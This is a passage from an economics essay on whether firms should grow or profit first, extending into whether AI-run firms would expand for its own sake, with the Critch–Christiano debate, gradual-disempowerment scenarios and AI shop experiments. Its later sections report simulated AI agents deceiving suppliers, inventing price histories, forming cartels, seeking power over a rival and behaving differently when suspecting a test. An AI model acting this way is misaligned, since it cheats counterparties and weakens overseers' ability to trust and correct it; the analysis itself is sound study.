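The gap is smaller after three years, and smaller still if profit is measured as return on capital. By that measure, 14.4% of the profit-first firms had both high growth and high profit in 1998, compared with 9.9% of the growth-first firms. The pattern held for firms of every size and age, though the results for retailers gave some support to growing first.

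Later studies found the same thing elsewhere. Ben-Hafaïedh and Hamelin (2023), in *Questioning the Growth Dogma*, repeated the comparison on almost 40% of the European Union's small and medium-sized firms. According to IÉSEG's *Growth or profitability*, the sample had more than 650,000 firms, and those that put profit first were 2.5 times as likely to reach high growth and high profit. *Is "Grow Your Business Fast at All Cost" a Sound Strategy*, from QUT, the Australian university where Davidsson and colleagues worked, adds that the result held in each of 28 countries and over periods of one to seven years, and treats the question as settled.

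QUT suggests that a firm with high profit at a modest size probably offers something that customers value and rivals can't match, so it can expand without cutting its prices. A firm without such an advantage has to cut prices and advertise to grow.

### Profit lasts longer than growth

The same pattern could appear even if growth had no effect on profit. Suppose a random third of firms grow fast each year. Profit is more stable, so a firm in the top or bottom third for profit has a 60% chance of staying there and a 20% chance of moving to the opposite third.

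Among profitable slow growers, 60% will still be highly profitable next year and a third of those will happen to grow fast, so 20% will have both high profit and fast growth. Among unprofitable fast growers, only 20% will become highly profitable and a third of those will grow fast again, so about 7% will have both. The profitable firms are three times as likely to end up with both, although growing first did not reduce the other firms' chances.

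These numbers are close to the real ones. Steffens, Davidsson and Fitzsimmons (2006), in *The Performance of Young Firms*, sorted the Australian firms into thirds by sales growth and by return on assets. Between 55% and 61% of the firms in the top third for profit were there again a year later, depending on how fast they had been growing. Only 31% to 35% of the firms in the top third for growth were there again, about what chance would produce.

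A fairer test compares firms that were equally unprofitable at the start. Based on the rates that Steffens and colleagues report, about 15% of the unprofitable firms that grew fastest had reached the top third for profit three years later, compared with 16% of those that grew slowest and 13% of those in between. Fast growth did not noticeably help or hurt these firms' chances of becoming profitable. Among firms that started in the top third for profit, 44% of the fastest growers and 46% of the slowest were still there after three years.

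A sample of 650,000 firms makes the gap between the two groups more certain, but doesn't show that the order of growth and profit caused it. Rivard (2014), a study for the Canadian government, partly addressed this objection by using a statistical model that controlled for lasting differences between firms, debt and staff pay. Firms that started with profit were still more likely to reach high growth and high profit. However, a firm's profit can persist from one year to the next for reasons unrelated to postponing growth.

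A weaker version of the practical advice still holds. A founder whose shops lose money should not expect opening more of them to make the business profitable, unless there is a particular reason to think costs will fall with size. IÉSEG's article makes an exception for new markets where one company is likely to take nearly all the business.

### When growth does raise profit

Some studies find that profit follows growth. Steffens and colleagues describe a 1990 review by Capon, Farley and Hoenig in which 88 studies linked growth to better financial results. Most of that link came from comparing firms in different industries, and it almost disappeared within an industry. Booming industries make many firms both larger and more profitable, so the link is little evidence of whether one bakery chain gains by outgrowing another.

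Evidence from France is more favorable to growth. In *Testing the Principle of "Growth of the Fitter"*, Alex Coad (2007) followed 9,721 French manufacturers from 1996 to 2002 and found that growth had a strong positive effect on profit. The method was designed to control for permanent differences between firms and to separate cause from effect. Coad concluded that the advantages of expanding, such as learning and lower costs, outweighed any Penrose effect.

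This doesn't necessarily contradict the Australian results. A bakery chain that raises its profit rate from 2% to 4% as it grows has gained from growth, but still counts as unprofitable if its rivals earn 10%. Coad's method can detect this improvement, while a method that sorts firms into a few broad groups will often miss it.

Coad, in *Exploring the processes of firm growth*, also found that in French manufacturing, employment usually grew first, followed by sales and then profit. But the study measured profit as an amount of money rather than a rate, so its rise can't show that owners gained from the expansion.

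A firm's age also seems to matter. *Like milk or wine*, by Coad, Segarra and Teruel, found that older Spanish manufacturers were better than young ones at turning higher sales into higher profit and productivity. This is some evidence against the idea that growing first suits young firms best.

### Do profitable firms grow faster?

Friedman's selection argument requires profitable firms to gain resources and expand, and there is some evidence that they do. *The growth-profitability nexus among Swedish SMEs* (2015) covered 26,721 small and medium-sized firms between 2008 and 2011 and found that higher profitability led to faster growth. In France, Coad found that past profit raised the growth of sales and employment but reduced the growth of value added (sales minus the cost of bought-in materials and services). Increases in profit were generally followed by little further growth.

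Giulio Bottazzi, Giovanni Dosi and their co-authors compared French and Italian manufacturers in 2010 and found that more productive firms tended to earn more, but that neither productivity nor profitability explained much about which firms grew. Profit can pay for growth, but many owners take the money out instead. Steffens and colleagues cite a survey of small business owners in which none considered employment growth an important goal.

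If profit has so little influence on growth, competition will be slow to shift an industry's capital towards its most profitable firms. Growth-seeking firms will then have more time before better-run rivals displace them, but they won't gain an advantage of their own, because they also need their growth to continue.

### Why fast growth rarely continues

Firms often grow in steps. A bakery that wins a contract to supply a supermarket may double its sales in one year and then have no second contract to win. Young firms in particular can grow quickly until they reach a workable size, and then stop.

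Daunfeldt, Halvarsson and Mihaescu (2016), in *High-Growth Firms*, found that high-growth firms start out with low profits and weak finances. They suggested that this could explain why so few of these firms keep growing fast.

Whether growth seems to persist also depends on how researchers measure it. Firms with the highest percentage growth seldom repeat it, while firms that add the most jobs often do so again. A company with 10,000 employees can add 300 every year and be among the biggest job creators while growing by 3% a year or less.

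If a firm in the fastest-growing third had a 35% chance of staying there each year, about one in 13,000 would stay for the next nine years. A few firms will have better odds because they have a lasting advantage, but in an economy with millions of firms, some will also grow fast for years by luck. Choosing Amazon as an example after it succeeded makes such long runs of growth look easier to achieve than they are.

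However, the long-run argument for growth-seekers requires much less than this. In the earlier comparison of two bakery chains, one grew by 7% a year and the other by 4%, which made the first about four times as large after 50 years. If luck also moved each chain's growth up or down by about 20 percentage points in a typical year, the slower chain would have a 38% chance of being larger after ten years, and still a 24% chance after 50.

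A lasting three-point difference in growth would also be very hard to detect in yearly data. If half of all firms averaged 7% growth and half averaged 4%, with the same random variation from year to year, the correlation between one year's growth and the next would be less than 0.01. It would take nearly 180 years of records to tell reliably which group a single firm belonged to.

The lack of persistence in these studies is strong evidence that plans to grow by 30% a year for decades will fail, but only weak evidence that firms lack a small advantage that compounds slowly. A few good years are not enough to show that a firm has such an advantage.

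### What happens to the firms that close

Most new firms don't last long enough for compounding to matter. Tillväxtanalys' *The Swedish Start-Up Firms of 1997* followed 19,232 start-ups whose founders mostly had little experience of their market. After 14 years, 1,517 of them (8%) were still in business. Their combined revenue was less than the whole group had earned in its first year, so the survivors' growth did not make up for the revenue lost when the other firms closed.

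Growing first didn't seem to make the Australian firms much more likely to close. After three years, 11.1% of the unprofitable fast growers and 11.8% of the profitable slow growers had left the sample. But Steffens and colleagues warn that these exits include sales of thriving businesses, so the two groups could have had very different outcomes despite their similar exit rates.

Among new Swedish firms in knowledge-intensive industries, higher profitability improved both survival and later growth. Growth helped profitability but reduced the chance of survival. In that situation, a study that includes only survivors will make growing first look too attractive, because it leaves out the firms that failed because they expanded. Rivard's sample has this problem, since it includes only firms with complete records for every year.

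### Growth that nobody may have wanted

None of these studies observed what managers were trying to do. Steffens and colleagues imagine two firms whose first-year accounts show the same high growth and low profit. One has a deliberate strategy of growing to lower its costs. The other grows only because its inexperienced founder misunderstands those costs and charges too little, which attracts many customers.

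Most firms in these samples are also too small to have the scattered shareholders Marris had in mind. The managers in his theory need a good profit rate to pay for growth, so their firm could easily be in the high-growth, high-profit group. The studies are therefore better evidence about firms that postpone profit than about managers who sacrifice some of it every year.

### Fast-growing companies and their shareholders

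Share prices offer another test, one that includes larger companies. Cooper, Gulen and Schill (2008), in *Asset Growth and the Cross‐Section of Stock Returns*, ranked American companies by how fast their total assets had grown and followed their shares over the next year. Between 1968 and 2003, the slowest-growing tenth returned 9.1% more than standard measures of risk would predict, and the fastest-growing tenth returned 10.4% less. Much of that 19.5-point gap comes from small companies, and it shrinks to 8.4 points a year when larger companies are given more weight. Cooper, Gulen and Schill (2015), in *The Asset Growth Effect in Stock Returns*, found that the difference lasts for up to five years.

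One explanation is that growing companies invest too much and shareholders realize it late. *Investment, financing activities and the predictability of stock returns* describes a 2004 study by Titman, Wei and Xie, in which shares in the 20% of companies with the largest increases in capital spending later returned about 1.5% a year less than expected. This explanation depends on the delay, because investors who expected the waste would have paid less for the shares from the start.

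Investors may also pay too much for growth. Low returns tend to follow growth that later reverses, and returns are lower when the reversal is more extreme, as we would expect if investors mistake a good year for a lasting trend. If so, managers needn't have done anything wrong, and a company with overpriced shares can benefit its existing owners by selling new shares to expand.

The other explanation is that fast-growing companies are less risky. Investors accept lower returns from safer companies, so these companies can invest more, as Japanese companies may have done when capital was cheap, and their shares return less afterwards. Low returns after fast growth could then be a sign that managers are serving their shareholders well.

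Lower risk can't easily explain the whole gap. Even by the smaller estimate, investors would have to require a return about eight percentage points a year lower from the fastest growers than from the slowest, beyond what the usual measures of risk explain. Overpricing seems a more plausible explanation for at least part of the gap, particularly among small companies.

It is also unclear how much of the effect comes from investment. A company's total assets include its factories, cash, unsold goods and the money its customers owe it. In *The use of asset growth in empirical asset pricing models*, Cooper, Gulen and Ion tested two leading models of share returns that use growth in total assets to measure investment. The models worked much less well with traditional measures of investment, or with measures that included intangible assets such as research. Growth in inventory and unpaid customer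 bills provided most of the useful information. A bakery chain with a warehouse full of unsold frozen bread, for example, has growing assets and probably disappointing returns ahead, even though its managers may not have opened any new shops.

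## Would AI managers pursue expansion for its own sake?

In Marris's theory, managers want a larger company because it brings them salary, power and status. An AI system that runs a company draws no salary, owns no stock options and isn't waiting for a promotion, so these motives don't carry over, though something else could replace them.

In the theory, managers need freedom as well as a motive to expand, and the part about freedom does carry over to AI managers. An AI manager could have plenty of it, because a board that meets a few times a year can't follow thousands of decisions a day. But freedom doesn't lead to expansion by itself. When American states protected companies from takeovers, the managers in Bertrand and Mullainathan's study opened fewer new factories.

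### What could replace the pay motive

The simplest reason an AI manager would pursue growth is that its owners told it to. They may tell it to maximize revenue because revenue is easy to measure, or because a sales target makes their rivals retreat. Without a minimum profit requirement, the AI could keep buying ads that cost more than they earned until the money ran out. The AI itself would have no preference for growth, and the owners could stop the expansion by changing the instruction.

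Training could create a preference that is harder to remove. Developers train many models by reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded behaviour more likely. In a 2025 report on an AI-run shop, Anthropic suggested that developers might use this method to reward sound business decisions.

Suppose a developer trains an AI on simulated young bakery chains that always have excellent sites to expand into. Opening every shop the chain can afford earns the highest reward, so nobody can tell during training whether the AI has learned to maximize value or just to open shops. Then a mature company with more cash than good sites puts the AI in charge. An AI that had learned to maximize value would pay out the spare cash to shareholders, while one that had learned to open shops would spend it on more shops.

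An AI might also seek resources as a means to something else, since money and computing power help with almost any goal. Anthropic's report warned that more autonomous AIs "may have reason to acquire resources without human oversight." This is a problem for owners only if the AI has a goal that they don't share. An AI that aimed solely at its owners' wealth would pay out cash it couldn't invest well. One that wanted computing power for a project of its own would gain nothing from a dividend, so it would retain more profit than its owners wanted. It might hoard cash, as many Japanese companies did in the 1990s, instead of opening more shops.

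A preference for growth could spread among AI managers through selection, without anyone choosing it. Owners can copy software exactly, which they can't do with a human manager. If new owners pick whatever software already runs the most capital, they will favour software that grows companies quickly. In the earlier bakery example, they would pick the fast-growing chain's software, even though the slower chain made its owners richer. New owners who compared shareholders' returns instead of size would pick the slower chain's software.

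### The production web

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), the AI researcher Andrew Critch tells a story in which training and competition work together. Tech companies sell "management assistant" software that recommends more profitable decisions, and managers soon let it run their staff directly. Companies that don't automate fall behind. The most automated ones, in industries such as materials, construction and utilities, start trading mainly with one another. Within a few years they have replaced nearly all their workers, who receive generous retirement packages, and formed a "production web" that needs no input from other companies.

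Critch loosely describes each company's objective as "maximizing production" in its industry, but the true objective is a large, opaque set of parameters that developers tuned for productive business practices when the software was new. People receive large amounts of cheap goods, so regulators struggle to show that anyone is being harmed. Board members can no longer tell whether their companies are serving humanity or merely appeasing it. Eventually the companies use up resources that people need and machines don't, such as farmland and drinking water.

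Critch tells the story in several versions. In one, engineers lose their jobs before managers, and in another, banks automate to keep up. In the fastest, software organizations build factories that each produce five more factories a day. The outcome is always the same because competitive pressure to produce rewards whoever takes the next step. Critch compares this to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up, so it may be easier to change the whole group's plan than one member's.

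### Why would an obedient firm want to maximize production?

In the comments beneath the story, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano asked why any company would have this goal if its AI was aligned with its shareholders, meaning it tried to do what they wanted. He agreed that competition would push firms to automate and invest as efficiently as possible. But an aligned firm would do the same, and then use the proceeds for its shareholders. Critch had not explained how the aim of benefiting shareholders could disappear if every machine in the company shared it.

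Critch replied that alignment is a matter of degree. In his scenario, the automated chief executive at first meets regularly with the board, which corrects its course. Then the board notices that these meetings make the company slower than its rivals, and tells the AI to act without the meetings. The AI may warn that its decisions will fit the board's wishes less well, but the board tells it to go ahead. Every board wishes the others would stop, but they fail to negotiate an agreement.

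Christiano thought such an AI was misaligned in the most ordinary sense. If it satisfies the board with each decision while drifting from what the board really wants, or behaves well only when someone can check, alignment research has failed at its central task. An aligned chief executive would explain the danger to its board. If food or oxygen became scarce, it would work as hard to secure them as other machines would to secure electricity.

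They also disagreed about who wins in the long run. Critch argued that entities with no plan for their resources except to acquire more tend to outcompete those that value other things, such as people's relationships with their children. Christiano answered that they win "very, very slowly". If the average saver reinvests 99% of income and one person reinvests 95%, that person's share of the economy will fall by about half as the economy grows 10,000-fold. Taxes usually move far more than that from high savers to low savers.

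The growth identity gives an even smaller loss. If everyone earns the same return, someone who reinvests 95% of it becomes about 6,900 times richer while the economy grows 10,000-fold, so their share falls by only 31%. But the result depends heavily on how much owners spend. Owners who consumed half their income would become about 105 times richer, and their share would shrink to about 1% of what it was. Christiano shows that people could keep up without giving up their values if they were willing to live on a small part of an enormous income.

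Christiano then asked why people who seek power for its own sake would outcompete people who care about human flourishing but invest to have influence later. Critch imagined two cultures that both want to preserve human values. A subculture that cares mainly about efficiency emerges inside one of them. Its advantage is too small to alarm regulators, but it adds up, and the other culture copies the subculture to avoid falling behind. Critch also borrowed the writer Wei Dai's idea that groups with uniform values coordinate more easily than groups with mixed ones. The parts of rival companies that maximize production might therefore cooperate with each other better than the companies' owners do.

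Christiano asked for a concrete example of this cooperation. An American manufacturer that freely shared its methods with Chinese rivals would fall behind one that sold them, so competition should eliminate the firm that shared. Critch suggested that two automated monopolies might agree to charge each other less if both gained. But two profit maximizers would do the same, so the example doesn't show that firms with a production goal have an advantage.

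Another participant asked why aligned AIs wouldn't design the missing agreement themselves. Carl Shulman added that aligned AI advisers would warn the American and Chinese governments of a coming catastrophe, and that the governments could probably reach a deal because so few of them would have to cooperate. Critch was less confident, and saw at least a 10% chance that a race to the bottom between cultures would end in human extinction this century.

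Both sides expect firms to automate and reinvest. Christiano thinks a firm will keep serving its owners if researchers learn to align a single AI with the people it works for, because serving them slows growth only a little. Critch expects imperfect alignment to weaken under pressure, and doubts that boards or governments will agree to reduce that pressure in time.

Critch's account of boards that stop checking is plausible and resembles what Berle and Means described. It explains how an AI manager would get its freedom, but not why the AI would use that freedom to expand. The account relies on opaque objectives left over from training to explain the expansion, and Christiano identified this as its weak point. Competition can make the problem worse by favouring firms with such objectives, but only if those firms grow faster than firms that serve their owners.

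### Firms that no longer need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a danger that doesn't depend on any AI seeking power. Consumer spending is about 70% of the American economy, and about 60% of national income goes to labour. To grow today, a firm has to hire people and sell things that people want, so even a badly run expansion gives them jobs or goods.

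If AI becomes better and cheaper than human workers, firms will have less reason to care about people, because they will no longer need them as workers and, once people have no wages to spend, will need them much less as customers. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to push companies to let AI decide on investments, suppliers and prices, because companies that insist on close human oversight will be slower. Investors will prefer companies that let AI decide, since a firm can copy an AI worker for the cost of computing power but needs years to train a person.

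In the milder outcome, people remain rich but have less and less say over what the economy produces, and most activity goes into projects such as ever larger computing centres. In the worse one, AI-run firms outbid people for land and energy, and necessities become unaffordable even though total output is growing. Growth under AI managers could eventually be of no use to any human, whereas in the managerial theories it costs shareholders part of their wealth.

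*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* objects that if AIs earn no wages, the income that no longer goes to wages goes to the owners of capital, who are people. Competition doesn't require these owners to give their companies away, because they can keep pace by letting AIs make as much money as possible without any oversight. On this view, the more likely danger is that a few people end up owning nearly everything.

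This is a good answer to the claim that people would lose their income, but it assumes the AIs are aligned. An owner who never checks on the company keeps the legal right to its profit but depends on the manager to pay it out.

### AI agents in charge of real shops

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a trial in which Anthropic and the evaluation company Andon Labs put an AI agent in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The shop was a fridge and some baskets, and a version of the Claude model nicknamed Claudius chose the stock and set the prices. Its instructions, which Willison quotes in *Project Vend*, included "Your task is to generate profits".

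Claudius lost money. It turned down $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, and gave staff a 25% discount when almost all its customers were staff. An economist who saw only the accounts might have mistaken it for a sales maximizer. Anthropic blamed the model's training as a helpful assistant, which made it too willing to please. This is evidence that training can give an AI habits that override its owner's instructions, though this habit benefited customers rather than helping the business grow.

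Anthropic's *Project Vend: Phase two* (2025) describes a second phase in which Claudius got newer models, better tools and an AI boss named Seymour Cash. Anthropic gave Cash a tool for setting goals, such as selling 100 items in a week or making no sales at a loss. In one message, Cash announced a quarterly revenue target of $15,000 and ended with "Build the empire." In another, Cash boasted of an "infinite pipeline across 4 continents".

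Cash's decisions were much less ambitious. In the same message in which it called for an empire, Cash banned margins below 50%. It then approved about eight requests for lenient treatment of customers for each one it refused. Anthropic made the decision to open the shop in New York and London, because its staff there felt left out. Weeks with losses largely disappeared, though Anthropic thought this might have happened in spite of Cash. Checklists that made Claudius research prices and delivery times helped more than Cash did.

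Andon Labs then moved on to full-sized businesses. In April 2026, its agent Luna began running Andon Market, a San Francisco boutique, with a three-year lease, a $100,000 budget and a credit card, according to NDTV's *Andon Market*. The title of Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026) suggests that Luna could overstock, but buying too many candles more likely reflects a bad forecast than a desire for growth. Luna also told Sherwood News that the shop might rent its back room to another business, which would be an odd plan for a manager who wanted to expand.

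The shop was losing money in September, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). In *KI-Geschäft in San Francisco*, Schäfer also reports losses and says the employees are content.

Andon Labs' AI agents are less independent than its co-founder Lukas Petersson suggested when he told Fortune (2026) that they ran businesses without a single human decision-maker. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that when Luna, one of these agents, decided to dismiss an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, it had forgotten the policy it had written itself. *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* (Pandey, 2026) adds that people reviewed the decision and carried it out. Because such agents have trouble acting unless someone prompts them, as Pandey also reports, they are unlikely to pursue expansion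 for its own sake.

In the newest test, Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, AIs think up real businesses and compete to make the most profit. Eight of the early entries had together made 11 sales and lost $1,142. These businesses were new, and early losses are normal even for companies that later do well.

### Simulated businesses and how the agents behaved

Simulations have produced better results. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a model runs a vending machine business for a simulated year and is scored on the money in its account at the end. A run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, according to TechFeed. In a version called the Arena, several models run competing machines at the same location and can email, trade with and pay each other.

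Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) gives September results for three models that each started with $500 and had to make as much money as they could.

| Model | Average final balance, alone | Final balance, Arena | Conduct toward suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $10,530 | Kept goods it hadn't paid for |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | $7,930 | Hid duplicate shipments |
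| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $8,094 | Invented price histories |

None of these three colluded with its rivals, but earlier models had. In other simulations at Andon Labs, Claude Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs. Claude Opus 5 broke 11 truces with competitors and paid customers $8.54 in refunds over six Arena runs, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655 in refunds and still won.

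This conduct is dishonest, but it suggests a pursuit of profit rather than size. A cartel makes money by raising prices, which means selling less. A manager who wanted sales for their own sake would refuse to join one, and would have good reason to pay refunds to keep customers.

The strongest hint of a wider ambition comes from Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, which describes some of the model's behaviour as "power-seeking". Fable 5 planned to turn a competitor into a dependent wholesale customer so that it could dictate the competitor's prices. But the model described this as "an opportunity to profit", and it had been instructed to make a profit, so control over the competitor may have been only a means to that end.

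Another possible case is Mona, an agent that also worked for Andon Labs. According to Distill Intelligence, a site that gathers company news, Mona lost money on one event in return for exposure. A single loss like this could just as easily be an investment in later profit.

The models' behaviour also depends on what they think is happening. Claude Opus 4.8 declined to collude, but according to *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench*, it seemed to fear a penalty rather than object on ethical grounds. Claude Fable 5.2 suspected throughout that it was taking a test and recalled details from a paper about it, as 新智元 reports in *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026). It placed only small orders, missed out on wholesale prices and came 12th. A model that believed the business was real might be less cautious, but it might also behave less well.

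None of these agents clearly preferred growth beyond what its instructions called for, but the experiments were not designed to detect such a preference. The simulated businesses pay no dividends, so an agent never has to choose between expanding and returning money to its owner. The simulations also end after a year, which is too soon for the effects of a small preference to compound.

A better test would offer the agent growth at a loss. Suppose it has $5,000 and six months left, and can spend $3,000 on a second machine that will earn only $2,000 in that time and can't be resold. An agent that wants the highest final balance will turn the offer down. If the agent correctly worked out that it would lose $1,000 and bought the machine anyway, that would be much better evidence of a growth preference than a message about building an empire.

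## Would the limits on growth still hold for firms run by AI?

An AI manager that wanted to expand a firm would still need customers, money, equipment and owners who didn't stop it. AI would loosen the limit set by management more than these other limits, because a firm can copy software instead of training people.

### Managers that a firm can copy

Since the 1930s, economists have cited the cost of coordinating people to explain why one giant firm doesn't make everything. In *An Economy of AI Agents*, Hadfield and Koh (2025) argue that many of the limits on a firm's size come from human traits. People can pass on only part of what they know, and most dislike work, so someone has to supervise them. AI agents can exchange information almost instantly, and developers could in principle design them not to shirk. Data from the agents' work can also improve every copy, so a firm's costs may keep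 falling as it grows.

Copying also weakens Penrose's limit, which was on how fast a firm can grow rather than how large it can get. Chatterji, Rock and Talamàs (2025), in *Transformative AI and Firms*, point out that what a model has learned is stored in its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. A firm can copy the weights to another machine, and the knowledge goes with them even if nobody can put it into words. The bakery chain in the earlier training example opened 40 shops a year because its experienced managers also had to train newcomers. If it could copy those managers, the number of new shops would depend on sites, ovens and money instead.

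In *What fully automated firms will look like*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) imagines Google replacing its 30,000 middle managers with copies of an AI chief executive, which could review every product and answer every customer. Patel was only 25% sure that the essay was roughly right. A forum post, *If all invested dollars are managed by agents*, goes further and assumes that an AI-run company never becomes too large to run well. In that scenario, the fastest-growing company gradually absorbs the others.

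Copying managers doesn't give the firm any knowledge that they lack. A copy of the bakery chain's best manager knows how to run a bakery but not a hotel. The large German companies that Hutzschenreuter and Horstkotte studied expanded more slowly after entering an unrelated industry. AI managers might also need time to learn a new business, though they might learn it faster than people do, and the firm would have to learn each lesson only once.

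### What could still hold management back

Copies of the same AI manager tend to make the same mistakes. If each of 100 human shop managers has a 10% chance of ordering far too much of a new product, about ten shops will probably end up with unsold stock. If copies of one AI run all 100 shops, there is a 90% chance that none will over-order and a 10% chance that all will. The average loss is the same, but a loss at every shop at once is more likely to bankrupt the chain. Hadfield and Koh give the example of the 2010 "flash crash", which wiped out about $1 trillion in 15 minutes. Automated trading probably made it worse.

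AI agents may also work badly together. Human colleagues rely on shared norms when their instructions don't cover a situation, but developers usually train AI agents for narrow goals, such as serving as many customers as possible. A purchasing agent trained only to minimize cost might buy flour that the baking agent can't use.

People may still have to check the agents' work. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) predicts that AI will soon overwhelm people's capacity to verify what it has discovered or built. If owners or regulators insist on human checks, something like the Penrose effect returns, because a chain with thousands of AI managers can expand only as fast as it trains auditors. A chain that skipped the checks could grow faster, and Critch expects company boards to give in to that temptation.

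The law could slow expansion in a similar way. Hadfield and Koh describe a rule that would make a registered person or company legally responsible for everything an AI agent does. Firms would then be more cautious about adding agents. But courts seldom hold people liable for harm they could not have foreseen or prevented, and AI agents often behave unpredictably. The alternative is to let people sue the agent itself, which would need its own assets for a court to seize.

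*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) proposes a new kind of company, run by AIs and owned by identifiable people. The owners would normally risk only what they had invested, so liability would do less to discourage expansion. The AI manager would give its subordinate agents limited digital permissions, such as permission to spend up to $100. Arbel and colleagues expect it to audit these agents regularly, since an agent with different goals could take the company's assets. Even a company without human employees would therefore have to pay for supervision.

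Cheaper coordination doesn't necessarily favour large firms. According to the economist Ronald Coase, firms exist because organizing work internally can cost less than buying it on the market, and AI could make both cheaper. *The Coasean Singularity?* (Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, 2025) expects AI agents to reduce the cost of finding trading partners and making contracts, though they may also congest markets and make prices harder to compare. If using the market becomes cheaper, a bakery chain might hire delivery vans by the hour instead of buying a delivery company.

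*The Headless Firm* (2026) predicts that small specialized agents will compete for work through a shared protocol, a set of rules for exchanging requests and results. Connecting every pair of 1,000 agents separately would take 499,500 arrangements, but with a shared protocol each agent connects only once. Hadfield and Koh, however, cite a model by Chen, Elliott and Koh in which falling costs inside firms suddenly turn an economy of many specialists into one with a few giants. The outcome depends on whether AI reduces costs more inside firms or between them.

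### A weaker penalty for growing fast

The Marris example can show what easier management would do to the bakery chain. Its profit rate was p = 0.15 − 7.8125g², and investors required a 10% return. Suppose AI managers handle expansion better, so that fast growth costs less profit:

p = 0.15 − 6g²

The growth rate that maximizes the chain's value rises from 4% to about 5.9%. The growth rate at which the valuation ratio falls to 1 rises from 8% to about 9.1%. The gap between these two rates narrows from 4 percentage points to about 3.2.

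Under AI managers, the chain's owners want it to grow at 5.9% instead of 4%. An outsider could mistake the faster growth for a sign that the managers had escaped the owners' control, because growing at 5.9% under human managers would have cost the owners about $7 million of the chain's value.

A slightly weaker penalty would end the conflict between owners and managers. If the profit rate were 0.15 − 5g², the chain's value would keep rising as growth approached 10%, so both would want the fastest growth the chain could sustain. This result assumes that the chain can grow forever at nearly the return investors require, but in practice the chain would run short of something else first.

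### Computing power, equipment and money

Patel expects computing power to replace talent as the limiting factor, because each additional copy of an AI manager needs more computing power to run. Restrepo's *We Won't be Missed* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion for the whole economy. In Restrepo's model, AI eventually does all the work that would otherwise hold back growth, and output then grows mainly because computing power grows.

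One firm can grow faster than the supply of computing power by outbidding others, but not all firms can do so at once. If they try, the price of computing power rises and their profit rates fall. The bakery chain also needs flour, ovens and good sites, which it can't copy.

Rivals can use AI managers too. Chatterji and colleagues expect that even a one-person company with many AI workers would face competitors that can add AI workers at almost no cost. If bakery chains pass their savings on through lower prices, none may end up more profitable than before.

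The growth identity, g = r × p, applies whoever manages the firm. Even if the AI-run chain retained all its profit, it could grow by only about 9.5% a year without outside money. That money may become more expensive, because Chatterji and colleagues expect the cost of capital to rise rapidly if advanced AI requires a lot of investment. Small changes in profit or in the cost of capital would cancel most or all of the increase in the growth rate that owners prefer:

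| Bakery chain | Best growth rate for owners | Growth rate at which v = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Human managers | 4.0% | 8.0% |
| AI managers | 5.9% | 9.1% |
| AI managers, profit rate one point lower | 4.2% | 8.2% |
| AI managers, investors require 11% | 3.6% | 8.2% |

The gap between the two growth rates is about as wide as it was under human managers if the profit rate is one percentage point lower, and wider if investors require an 11% return. AI therefore narrows the conflict between managers and owners only if it makes expansion easier without also increasing competition or raising the cost of capital.

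Finance could also stop limiting growth. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) studies when automation earns enough to pay for its own expansion and no longer relies on workers' savings. Firms in that position could ignore investors who disliked their plans. Jensen worried about the same freedom in oil companies that had more cash than good projects.

### Growth without human customers

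A bakery chain can't outgrow people's demand for bread for long, though an AI manager could move it into other products. But if AI takes over most paid work, firms across the economy may have too few buyers for what they make. In *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, Imas asks whether firms that expect weak demand will keep investing, using the example of an island of 100 workers and 10 owners. If machines replaced the workers and the owners shared nothing, the machines could catch far more fish than the owners would eat.

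Sharma's 2026 paper *Growth Without Us* describes how firms that trade with one another could keep growing without any human consumption. A mining company buys robots, and the robot maker buys metal. Both buy electricity from a power company, which needs metal and robots to build more plants, so each company's expansion raises demand for the others' products.

Suppose 100 machines can build 10 more machines in a year and nobody uses them for anything else. The number of machines then grows by 10% a year. Someone who borrows 100 machines can return 110 a year later, so competition among borrowers will push the interest rate up to 10% as well. When the two rates are equal, Sharma finds that people's share of ownership shrinks at the rate at which they consume their wealth:

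change in human share = (interest rate − consumption rate) − growth rate

If people consume 3% of their wealth each year, their wealth grows by 7% while the economy grows by 10%. Their share falls by about 3% a year and halves in about 23 years. By then their wealth would have grown about fivefold, so they would not be poor, but the economy would have grown tenfold. Their votes as shareholders, and perhaps their political influence, would shrink with their share.

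This calculation assumes that people live off their wealth and earn no wages, that everyone earns the same return, and that people already own only a small part of the economy. If they owned 90% of the machines, their consumption would reduce the economy's growth to 7.3%, barely more than the 7% growth of their wealth. Their share would then take about 80 years to halve, even if the other owners consumed nothing. If people owned everything, their share couldn't fall.

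The argument therefore requires firms without human owners. An earlier paper, *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (2019), suggests that these could be firms with no effective owners, such as nonprofits, or firms owned by other firms. They could reinvest all their profits, so they would outcompete firms that pay profits to households. Demand would eventually shrink to little more than firms' own investment. The paper concedes that this "would serve no purpose" but predicts that competition will favour the fastest-growing firms anyway.

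However, firms can own one another without removing human owners. In Iwai's example of twelve Japanese companies, outside shareholders lost their majority of the votes but kept their claim on the full value of the businesses. That claim disappears only if the outsiders sell every share or the firms never pay them anything. The law would also require human owners for the companies that Arbel and colleagues propose, though a legal owner who never receives a payout gains little from ownership.

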